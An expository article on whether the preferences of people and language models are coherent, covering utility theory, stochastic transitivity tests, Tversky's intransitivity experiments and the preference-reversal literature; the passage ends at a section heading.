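# How coherent are the preferences of people and language models? The experimental evidence

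## What does it mean for preferences to be coherent, and how can that be tested?

Someone prefers one thing to another when they like it more, want it more or would choose it over the other. In economics and decision theory, preferences are coherent when they fit into a single ranking from best to worst, with ties allowed. Economists and psychologists have tested since the 1950s whether people's choices fit such a ranking. More recently, computer scientists have begun to run the same tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

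Researchers disagree about the results. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and concluded that the larger models have coherent preferences that amount to a system of values. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven models repeated comparisons and concluded that several competing rankings often explain the answers better than one does. Part of the dispute is about what answers an experimenter should expect from a model that has a single ranking but chooses with some randomness.

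### From comparisons to numbers

A chooser can strictly prefer A to B, or be indifferent, which means she considers them equally good. Her preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C, and the same rule holds for "finds at least as good as". Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they meet both conditions. Economists more often call such preferences rational, a word that has many other connotations.

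Completeness and transitivity can each fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. She may not be indifferent, because a small bonus on one side would settle a true tie but might well leave her still undecided. Transitivity can fail when differences are too small to notice. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee in a row, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent at every step, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

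Differences too small to see can also produce a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The encyclopedia's example has three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Box A's red ball is visibly nicer than box B's, while box C's is between them in quality and looks the same as either. Among the green balls, the only visible difference is that B's is nicer than C's, and among the blue balls, that C's is nicer than A's. A buyer who goes by what she can see will therefore choose A over B for the red ball, B over C for the green and C over A for the blue.

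A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* gives the central theorem for a finite set of options: a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. To construct one from such preferences, let each option's score be the number of options in the set that it is at least as good as, including itself. If the chooser prefers A to B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything B is at least as good as. A's score also counts A itself, which B's score does not because B is not at least as good as A, so A's score is higher. If the chooser is indifferent between two options, both are at least as good as exactly the same options, so their scores are equal. Completeness guarantees that every pair falls under one of these cases. Conversely, a single cycle of strict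 preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, rules out every utility function, because A's number would have to be larger than itself.

Only the order of the utility scores matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as scores of 900, 2 and 1. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Preferences and utility*, treat preferences as the answers to a questionnaire about every pair of options, which do not show how strongly anyone feels. A utility function in this sense also does not have to correspond to pleasure or to any quantity that the chooser computes.

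Cyclic preferences are thought to matter because they make a chooser exploitable. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. She would pay a dealer ten cents to swap A for C, ten more to swap C for B and ten more to swap B for A. She would then have her original stamp and thirty cents less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this "money pump" works only if we also assume that she will always pay something for a swap she prefers, whatever she has already paid.

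### Gambles

Many choices are between gambles, and for these there is a more demanding standard. A chooser meets it if she ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their possible outcomes. Suppose someone's utilities are 10 for a week by the sea, 6 for a weekend in town and 0 for staying at home. A coin toss between the sea and home has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so she should prefer the weekend in town. If the chance of the sea rises to 70%, the gamble's expected utility rises to 7, and she should prefer the gamble.

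Squaring the three utilities gives 100, 36 and 0. The ranking of the trips has not changed, but the coin toss is now worth 50 and the weekend 36, so she should toss the coin. The gaps between utilities therefore matter for gambles, as well as their order. Preferences can also be coherent without following expected utility. If someone ranks gambles purely by their worst possible outcome, her preferences never form a cycle. Yet no assignment of utilities makes her rankings follow expected utility, because she considers a 99% chance of the sea with a 1% chance of home no better than home for certain.

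### Saying and choosing

Experimenters learn about preferences in two ways. A stated preference is what a chooser says she prefers when her answer has no consequences, as in most surveys. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from her choices when she receives or carries out what she chose. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. His proposal was influential, but most economists have not gone that far.

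Stated and revealed preferences are easy to confuse in studies of language models. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choice, a format that allows only the answers "A" or "B". In one question, the language model being tested must choose between saving a child from a terminal illness and saving an AI company's model from deletion. The reply has no effect on any actual child or model, so it expresses a stated preference. The paper's main text describes the preferences this way, but its appendix sometimes calls them revealed.

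### When the same question gets different answers

The definitions so far assume that a person answers a given question the same way every time, but people do not. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) considers several ways to handle this. A theorist could call every deviation a mistake, or claim that the options differed between the two occasions, since a dollar now is different from a dollar in ten minutes. A theorist could also treat every reversal as indifference, at the risk of finding indifference nearly everywhere. Davidson and Marschak preferred to base the theory on the probability that a person chooses A over B.

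Random utility models do this in a simple way. Each option has a score, the model adds fresh random noise to both scores at every choice, and the option with the higher total wins. In the version that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s, the noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution:

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) )

Here μ is an option's average score and σ² the variance of its noise. Φ converts a gap in standard deviations into a probability, so that a gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 1 gives 84%. The Bradley-Terry model uses a slightly different curve and a single number θ per option:

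P(A over B) = exp(θ(A)) / ( exp(θ(A)) + exp(θ(B)) )

In these models, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. The higher-scoring option has a 73% chance of being chosen when the difference is 1, and an 88% chance when it is 2. Researchers mostly use the models to estimate scores from observed choices, by finding the scores that best reproduce the choice frequencies.

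Transitivity has to be restated when preferences are expressed as probabilities, and Davidson and Marschak defined two versions that are still in use. Suppose someone picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that they pick A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that they do so at least as often as the larger of the other two rates, which is 80% here. Picking A over C 60% of the time would meet the weak condition but fail the strong one.

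A Bradley-Terry chooser always meets both conditions, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. A Thurstone chooser always meets the weak condition, because the option with the higher average score is chosen more than half the time, but meeting the strong condition depends on the noise. Suppose the average scores of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −0.5, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. Then A is chosen over B 84% of the time but over C only 69% of the time, even though C has the lowest average, because C's score varies so much. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition of such models, in which the noise has the same distribution for every option. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each option its own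 variance, so failures of the strong condition alone do not refute it.

Someone can violate even the weak condition while having coherent preferences at every moment. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), imagine a professor who chooses between two meeting places at a time and always picks the one closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday and C, A, B on Friday. Over a term, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her majority choices form a cycle because her ranking changes from day to day, though it is consistent on each day.

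Another test for choosers like her is whether their choices could all come from strict rankings, possibly a different one each time. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. So if a chooser picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, both must hold in the ranking at least 80% of the time, and the chooser must pick A over C at least that often. In general, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) cannot exceed 1, a condition known as the triangle inequality. A second professor in the story picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but picks A over C only 70% of the time. No mixture of rankings produces those figures, even though his majority choices are transitive.

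| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, scores 2, 1, 0 | 73% | 73% | 88% | met | met | met |
| Thurstone, unequal noise | 84% | 57% | 69% | met | failed | met |
| First professor | 67% | 67% | 33% | failed | failed | met |
| Second professor | 90% | 90% | 70% | met | failed | failed |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 50% | met | met | met |

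Someone with no preferences who chooses by flipping a coin satisfies every condition on choice probabilities, so passing these tests means little unless we also check how far the probabilities are from 50%.

### Counting cycles

Many experimenters ask each question only once and count the cycles. Three options make three pairs, and with two possible answers per pair there are eight possible patterns of answers. Six of these are rankings, and the other two are cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, or the reverse. Choosing by coin flip produces each pattern equally often, so it gives a cycle 25% of the time. That is the baseline for any cycle rate reported on triples, and a rate of 20% is close to what random choice would produce.

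Random answers are much more likely to fail a test that requires the whole set to be free of cycles. Five options make ten pairs, which can be answered in 1,024 ways. Only 120 of these match a ranking of the options, so someone who answered by flipping a coin would avoid a cycle about 12% of the time.

A cycle rate above zero does not establish cyclic preferences either, because noise can also produce cycles. The Bradley-Terry chooser in the table has a utility function, but with fresh noise at each question she will still produce a cycle on about 13% of triples like hers. Counts can also mislead because two choosers who are each one reversed answer away from a perfect ranking can have very different numbers of cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with the whole numbers from 0 to 101. A chooser who always prefers the larger number, except that she takes 0 over 2, has one cycle.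 If her only exception is instead 0 over 101, she has a hundred.

In a forced-choice test, someone who has no preference between two options must still pick one, so the data look complete even if her preferences are not. If she picks at random, her lack of a preference can produce a cycle in the data.

### Three families of test

Pairwise choices are the most direct test of coherence and the one used most often with language models. The experimenter offers two options at a time, then looks for cycles, checks conditions on the choice probabilities, or fits a random utility model.

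Experimenters can also test coherence with budget choices, which are more like shopping. The chooser divides a sum of money among goods, and the experimenter changes the prices and the budget from round to round. The analyst then checks whether one utility function could explain all the purchases. The condition for this is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), and the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how close a chooser comes to meeting it.

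The remaining family of tests keeps the options the same and changes the question. An experimenter may ask people to choose between two bets and later name a price for each, or show a language model the same pair in reverse order. The answers to each version of the question can be free of cycles and fit a utility function well, so the inconsistency appears only when someone compares the two rankings and finds that the bet at the top of one is at the bottom of the other.

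## Do people's preferences run in circles?

Several experimenters looked for cycles in people's choices in the 1950s and early 1960s and found no significant ones. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce cycles on purpose. He started from a plausible way of choosing that would lead to cycles, designed options to encourage it, and looked for people who used it.

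### Tversky's gambles

His main experiment used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw two cards at a time. Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. $5.00 is obviously more than $4.75, but a disc that is 7/24 black looks much like one that is 8/24 black. Tversky expected some people to compare the chances first and to choose by the prize whenever the chances looked about the same.

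Suppose someone ignores differences of 3/24 or less in the chance of winning. She chooses a over b, because the chances differ by only 1/24 and a has the bigger prize. For the same reason she chooses b over c, c over d and d over e. But the chances for a and e differ by 4/24, so she chooses e for its better odds, which completes a cycle. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

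Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for signs of the rule. They chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between a and e. He kept the eight who favoured the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but favoured e over a. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session, the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

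The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that majority choices not form a cycle, and all their violations were in the direction Tversky had predicted. The violations were significant for five people by his statistical test. When Tversky interviewed the participants, one described the rule almost exactly. When asked whether it could make his choices intransitive, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

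Tversky found a similar pattern when students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told them that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Among the 15 of 36 students who passed the screening, majority choices formed a cycle in 31% of triples. The expected figure was 20% if their underlying choice probabilities had met the weak condition. A few of them emphatically denied that their choices could be intransitive and asked to see the record.

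These rates come from selected people and specially designed options, so they do not show how common cycles are in general. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances of winning.

Tversky also proved that preferences can be cyclic even when the chooser ignores nothing. Suppose a chooser compares two options one attribute at a time, turns each difference into an advantage for one option, and adds up the advantages. With three or more attributes, this procedure guarantees transitivity only if every advantage is proportional to the difference in subjective value. If doubling a difference more than doubles the advantage on even one attribute, some set of options will produce a cycle.

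### When changing one's mind looks like a cycle

The first major objection was that Tversky had used the wrong distribution to judge significance, which, as Regenwetter and colleagues recount, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985. The standard chi-square test does not work for a hypothesis made up of inequalities, such as "at least half the time", when the best-fitting probabilities lie at the limit. Using the correct distribution, Iverson and Falmagne found that only one of Tversky's violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis.

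Regenwetter and colleagues raised a further objection, that a person's majority choices can be cyclic even if she has a consistent ranking every time she chooses. This is true of the professor who always meets her student at the nearest place, because her ranking changes from day to day. Tversky's participants may have been like her, drawn to the big prize at one moment and to the better odds at another. To test this, the researchers used the triangle inequality, which any mixture of strict rankings must satisfy.

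To derive it, take any ranking of A, B and C. Give it one point if A is above B and one point if B is above C, and subtract a point if A is above C. A ranking that earns both points must put A above C, so its total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A ranking that earns only one of the points has a total of at most 1, and a ranking that earns neither has a total of 0. Since no ranking can score more than 1, the average over a mixture of rankings cannot either. That average is

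P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

because each probability is the share of occasions on which the chooser's ranking has the two options in that order. A cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A would score 2. For five options there are 20 such inequalities, and if a chooser meets all of them, some mixture of rankings can reproduce her choices exactly.

Tversky's first participant chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%. The sum 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15 is above the limit of 1, and the participant's choices also violate five of the other inequalities. But each percentage is based on only 20 choices, so an excess of 0.15 is about one standard error. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together and obtained a p-value of 0.34, so a mixture of rankings could easily have produced these results.

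This may seem surprising when the participant's majority choices form such a clear cycle, but any ranking that puts e above a must also reverse at least one of the four neighbouring pairs. The participant chose e over a 85% of the time, so if the choices came from a mixture of rankings, the reversals in neighbouring pairs would have to add up to at least 85%. They add up to 75% (25% + 15% + 20% + 15%), only 10 percentage points short.

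Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly, with another right at the conventional threshold of 0.05. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 students, without screening them first. They used Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, a second set of money gambles with equal expected values, and a third set whose prizes included sandwiches and movie rentals. Seventeen students passed the test on all three sets, and the other failed it on both sets of money gambles. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports a similar result for moral choices, where the choices of all 28 participants were consistent with a single ranking plus noise. However, that model performed poorly when the researchers put tighter limits on how often people could make errors.

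Someone can pass the triangle test and still have cyclic preferences. Suppose a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A on half of all occasions, and makes the opposite three choices on the other half. Her preferences are cyclic every time, but each of her choice rates is 50%, so she satisfies every inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect about 77% of violators, but they drew those violators at random from all possible sets of choice rates outside the test's limits, so the estimate does not cover people like her, whose choice rates are within the limits.

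### Errors and repeated cycles

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum warns in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (2013) that choice rates alone can mislead when a person's choices are not independent of each other or their preferences change during the experiment. His true-and-error models instead use the whole pattern of answers. They assume that a person has a set of true preferences at any given time, which may be cyclic, and answers each question wrongly with some fixed probability.

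Experimenters estimate the error rates by asking every question twice within a short period, during which true preferences presumably stay the same. Suppose people contradict themselves on a question 18% of the time. This happens when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, so the error rate e satisfies 2e(1 − e) = 0.18, which gives e = 10%.

With this error rate on all three questions, someone who truly ranks A over B over C will produce a cycle by mistake about 9% of the time, and the same cycle twice in a row less than 1% of the time. Someone whose true preferences are cyclic will show that cycle 73% of the time, and twice in a row 53% of the time. A repeated cycle is therefore much better evidence of cyclic preferences than a single one.

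Researchers who took this approach found few people with true cycles. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) objected that Tversky's analysis had not allowed each participant to have a different true ranking, and they repeated the test. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 paper by Birnbaum and co-authors, reports that neither that study nor later ones reproduced Tversky's pattern. Very few participants in the 2016 experiment, if any, were truly intransitive. Birnbaum (2010) also tested the wider family of rules that includes Tversky's and found that few people's choices fit any of them.

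Other researchers think the cycles are real. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reanalyzed six replications of Tversky's lottery task by fitting a simplified version of his attribute-by-attribute model to each person's choices. The model fitted most people well, and many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity where it predicted they would. A mixture of rankings could also produce such violations, so the fit supports Tversky's explanation but doesn't rule out a mixture.

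Some experimenters have looked for cycles with different gambles. Suppose lottery A is equally likely to pay $2, $4 or $9, lottery B $1, $6 or $8, and lottery C $3, $5 or $7. If each lottery is drawn independently, there is a 5/9 chance that A pays more than B, and the same chance that B pays more than C and that C pays more than A. Someone who always chooses the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, although all three have an expected value of $5. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries this way and reported cycles that they could not explain by noise, but more of the cycles went in the opposite direction than in the direction this rule predicts. A later true-and-error analysis found small but significant violations of transitivity in four of the 11 triples.

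### What response times add

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to test whether cycles come from errors. People usually take longer over close decisions and make more errors on them, so cycles that come from errors should include some slow choices. The researchers reanalysed two earlier experiments, one with 60 participants and one with 30 who made their choices in a brain scanner. They called a choice fast if the participant's average time for that pair was below their own median. All the choices were fast in 54% of the majority cycles in the larger experiment and 90% of those in the scanner experiment.

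Their main test extends a method that Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Nick Netzer had introduced in *Time Will Tell* (2018). Suppose someone chooses x over y most of the time. The method counts this as a true preference for x only if, for every time limit t,

P(x over y) × Fₓ(t) ≥ P(y over x) × Fᵧ(t)

where Fₓ(t) is the share of her choices of x that took no longer than t, and Fᵧ(t) is the same for y. In other words, however short the time limit, she must have chosen x within it at least as often as y. If the less frequent choice is often the quicker one, the result is inconclusive.

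The professor chooses A over B on two days out of three, but on both days A is only one place above B in her ranking. On the third day, B is the nearest option and A the farthest. If she decides more quickly when the difference is larger, her choices of B will be her fastest, so the method will not classify her as truly preferring A. The method is designed to detect which option has the higher average utility. Each option's average utility is a single number, so the averages always form a ranking, even if the chooser's utilities change from moment to moment, and no mixture of utility functions can produce a cycle in them.

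One participant in the scanner experiment chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 65% of the time. The same person chose the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 90% of the time, but chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one 60% of the time. All three preferences passed the test. This person preferred the better odds when the gambles were close and the bigger prize when they were further apart, which is the reverse of Tversky's rule. Another participant had a similar cycle, with rates of 55%, 80% and 60%, but one of the three preferences failed the test.

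Alós-Ferrer and colleagues looked at every loop of options that could have formed a cycle. In the larger experiment, they could determine all the preferences around 21% of loops, and an average of 19% of these were true cycles. In the scanner experiment, they could determine the preferences around 54% of loops, and 14% of these were true cycles. The share of true cycles varied widely between individuals, from 2% to 40% in the larger experiment and from 0% to 50% in the scanner experiment.

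Multiplying the averages suggests that the researchers identified true cycles in about 4% of all loops in the larger experiment and about 7.5% in the scanner experiment. These are probably the best current estimates of how common true cycles are, but they are percentages of loops, not people. The researchers call their results a lower bound because some of the undetermined loops may also be true cycles. That bound is uncertain, though, because the mathematical proof is about a person's true choice rates and response times, and the scanner experiment had only 20 choices per pair. A rate of 60% means 12 choices out of 20, and someone flipping a coin 20 times would get at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. The method also assumes that the strength of a preference determines response time in the same way for every pair. Both experiments used gambles chosen to test transitivity, so the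 rate for everyday choices could be quite different.

### Money pumps in the laboratory

Tversky's participants lost little expected value by choosing in cycles. Someone who chose a over b lost about 12 cents, and the loss was smaller for other neighbouring pairs. Nobody asked them to pay to swap one gamble for another, as in a money pump.

Experimenters have offered such trades to people with a related inconsistency, who choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down. Suppose someone prefers bet P to bet Q, but prices P at $5 and Q at $8. A dealer can sell her Q for $8, let her swap it for P, and then buy P back for $5. She ends up with no bet and $3 less. When experimenters repeatedly used trades like these to make people lose money, the inconsistency became less common. But the losses fell specifically on people whose prices contradicted their choices, so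 participants may simply have learned to avoid that combination of answers.

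## Why do people choose one bet and put a higher price on another?

Economists call this mismatch between choices and prices a preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted the effect before they tested for it. They paired, for example, a safe bet (a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1) with a long shot (a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2). The expected values are $3.95 and $3.94. A person's price for a bet should be the amount of cash she considers as good as the bet. If she has a single ranking of bets and cash, the bet she prefers must also get the higher price.

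The two psychologists had noticed in earlier work that people pay most attention to the chances of winning when they choose, and to the amounts of money when they name a price. So they expected many people to choose safe bets but put higher prices on long shots.

### Students, casino players and sceptical economists

In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. All the money was imaginary. When students had chosen the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time, and 127 of them did so every time. When they had chosen the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time. On average, the students priced safe bets 7 cents below their expected value and long shots $3.56 above it.

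Another 66 students named the highest price they would pay to buy each bet. These prices were lower than the selling prices, and reversals were less common. Unlike reversals with selling prices, some reversals with buying prices are consistent with expected utility, because paying for a bet lowers every amount the buyer could end up with.

Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their last experiment to rule out carelessness. Fourteen students answered each question three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the final round, and then played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. Eleven of them made at least one predicted reversal. The researchers interviewed one student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot all three times. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

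Random errors could produce some reversals, so the researchers tested a model of such errors. In this model, a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, which is the same for choosing and pricing, but sometimes answers wrongly, at rates that can differ between the two tasks. The frequencies of the four possible combinations of answers then determine p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25. The three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32, so errors of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

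Lichtenstein and Slovic then repeated the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). Forty-four people completed the game, including seven Las Vegas dealers. They gambled their own money, mostly with chips worth 5 or 10 cents, and their results ranged from a loss of $82.75 to a win of $83.50. The reversal rate was 81%.

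The casino players also faced the same bets with wins and losses swapped, so that the long shot carried a small chance of a large loss. Of those who chose the long shot, 76% would have paid more to get rid of it than to get rid of the other bet. This is evidence against the idea that people ask high prices for everything, or for long shots because they want to keep them and play. The 76% figure excludes about a third of the answers, mostly because players had put a positive price on one bad bet and a negative price on the other.

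Economists were slow to accept these findings. Grether and Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They paid 44 students a flat fee and 46 others an amount that depended on their answers. Reversals occurred in both groups, but at a higher rate among the students whose pay depended on their answers.

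| Participants | Stakes | Priced the long shot higher after choosing the safe bet | Priced the safe bet higher after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices | Real | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players | Real, own money | 81% | 10% |
| 44 students, Grether and Plott | Flat fee | 56% | 10% |
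| 46 students, Grether and Plott | Real | 70% | 13% |

Students with a real stake chose the safe bet less often than those paid a flat fee, so they had fewer occasions to make the predicted reversal. Predicted reversals made up about 27% of all pairs in the flat-fee group and 25% in the real-stakes group, so the last two rows are not evidence that incentives make people less consistent.

### Which of the answers is out of line?

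A reversal might mean that someone's preferences are cyclic. Suppose she chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. If both prices are accurate, she prefers the long shot to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. Or her preferences may be transitive and one of the prices wrong.

Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to tell these cases apart in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). As well as choosing between the bets and pricing them, their participants chose between each bet and a fixed amount of cash. The researchers then looked at the reversals in which the cash amount lay between the two prices, like $5 in the example. Each of the four possible pairs of answers has a different explanation:

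| Safe bet or $5? | Long shot or $5? | Explanation | Share of these reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Long shot | Cyclic preferences | 10% |
| $5 | $5 | Long shot overpriced | 66% |
| Safe bet | Long shot | Safe bet underpriced | 6% |
| Safe bet | $5 | Both prices wrong | 18% |

People therefore overpriced the long shot in about 84% of these reversals. They said it was worth more than a guaranteed sum of money, but took the money when offered a choice between the two.

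Lichtenstein and Slovic had already suggested that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for everything else, but not by enough. A safe bet with a $4 prize needs little adjustment, whereas a long shot with a $16 prize needs a lot, so its price ends up too high. Tversky and his co-authors proposed a more general principle, that an attribute gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. Prizes, unlike chances, are in dollars, so they get more weight when people set a price. The principle also predicts reversals when no risk is involved, and Tversky and his co-authors found that people chose a smaller, earlier payment but put a higher price on a larger, later one.

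### Could the payment method be responsible?

Some economists thought the reversals were created by the method experimenters used to encourage honest prices. In the usual procedure, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964, the participant owns a bet and states the lowest price she would accept for it. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, she plays the bet.

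Suppose the bet is worth $5 to her. If she asks for $4 and the offer is $4.50, she sells for less than the bet is worth to her. If she asks for $6 and the offer is $5.50, she misses a sale she would have liked. Asking for $5 avoids both mistakes.

However, this reasoning relies on the independence axiom of expected utility. The axiom requires that if someone prefers X to Y, she also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the gamble is the same. Many people violate it. In an example from Kahneman and Tversky, most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair offers a one-in-four chance of each option in the first. Naming a price also creates a larger gamble, with some chance of playing the bet and some chance of receiving one of various offers instead. Karni and Safra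 (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, showed that without independence, a person with transitive preferences may do best by putting a higher price on the bet she likes less.

Charles Holt made a related argument in 1986 about experiments that pay for only one answer, drawn at random at the end. A participant might treat the whole experiment as a single gamble and look for the best combination of answers. If her preferences violate independence, that combination could include the safe bet even though she would take the long shot if this were the only choice she had to make.

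These arguments cannot explain the reversals in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first two experiments, where no payment depended on the answers. Tversky and his co-authors also avoided the usual procedure by having some participants play either the bet they had chosen from a pair or the one they had priced higher, so only the order of the prices mattered. These participants' reversals were similar to those of participants who answered hypothetically.

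Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, asked only for choices instead of prices. They gave 200 people sets of three options, such as a 30% chance of £18, a 60% chance of £8 and £4 for certain, and had them choose between pairs. They were looking for a cycle in which someone chooses the £8 bet over the £18 bet, £4 over the £8 bet, and the £18 bet over £4. If asked for prices, someone with these preferences would accept less than £4 for the £8 bet and demand more than £4 for the £18 bet, and so would show the usual reversal.

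Their prediction came from regret theory, in which people compare what each option would give them in the same circumstances and put disproportionate weight on large differences. The gap between £18 and £4 then matters more than the gaps between £18 and £8 and between £8 and £4 combined. Tversky had shown that this kind of attribute-by-attribute comparison could lead to cycles.

Between 14% and 29% of answers formed a cycle, depending on the set. Ninety-eight people produced cycles only in the predicted direction, and 19 only in the opposite direction. Holt's argument cannot explain this difference. Someone who sees the experiment as one big gamble has the same chance of playing each of the three bets whichever direction her cycle takes, so she has no reason to favour one direction.

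It is less certain that these people truly had cyclic preferences. Loomes and colleagues assumed that random errors would produce both cycles equally often, but that depends on people's rankings. In the example above, the most common ranking was £4 first, the £8 bet second and the £18 bet last. Someone with this ranking needs only one error to produce the predicted cycle but two to produce the opposite one. If errors were equally likely on all three questions, at most 15% of people with any given ranking would produce the predicted cycle by accident. In one set, 28 out of 100 people did, so errors could explain this only if some questions were much harder than others.

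Cubitt, Munro and Starmer (2004), in *Testing explanations of preference reversal*, again compared people's choices with the prices they gave, using better controls for the economic explanations. They still found reversals, in a pattern that fit none of the best-known explanations economists had proposed.

### Trading and experience

People might stop reversing their preferences if reversals cost them money or if they had more practice. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) ran money pumps on people who showed reversals. Most of the reversals disappeared after a few trades, though people may only have learned not to contradict themselves.

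Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, used less direct feedback. Their participants priced bets in an auction where the winner trades at the next-best bid, so it made sense to bid what the bet was worth to them. The usual reversals appeared in the first round, with or without financial incentives. After five rounds, people's bids were generally consistent with their choices, and the remaining reversals no longer went mostly in one direction. People who priced bets individually, with the usual random offers, started out much the same but did not show the same result by the fifth round, so repetition alone does not explain the change.

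An auction could help people discover what a bet is worth to them, but it also shows them what other people think it is worth. If someone lowers her price for a long shot after seeing a low market price, she may have learned about her own preferences or she may be following the market.

Markets do not always have this effect, either. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) ran repeated markets that controlled for factors earlier researchers had neglected. With repetition, the gap between what people demanded to sell something and the lower price they would pay to buy it shrank, but preference reversals did not decline. This makes it hard to argue that market experience generally reveals a consistent ranking people already had.

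Describing bets differently can reduce preference reversals even without trading. Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, described bets as played once, 10 times or 100 times. They found the usual reversals for single plays and fewer for repeated plays, where it is more natural to think about a bet's average payout.

### Constructed preferences or biased measurements?

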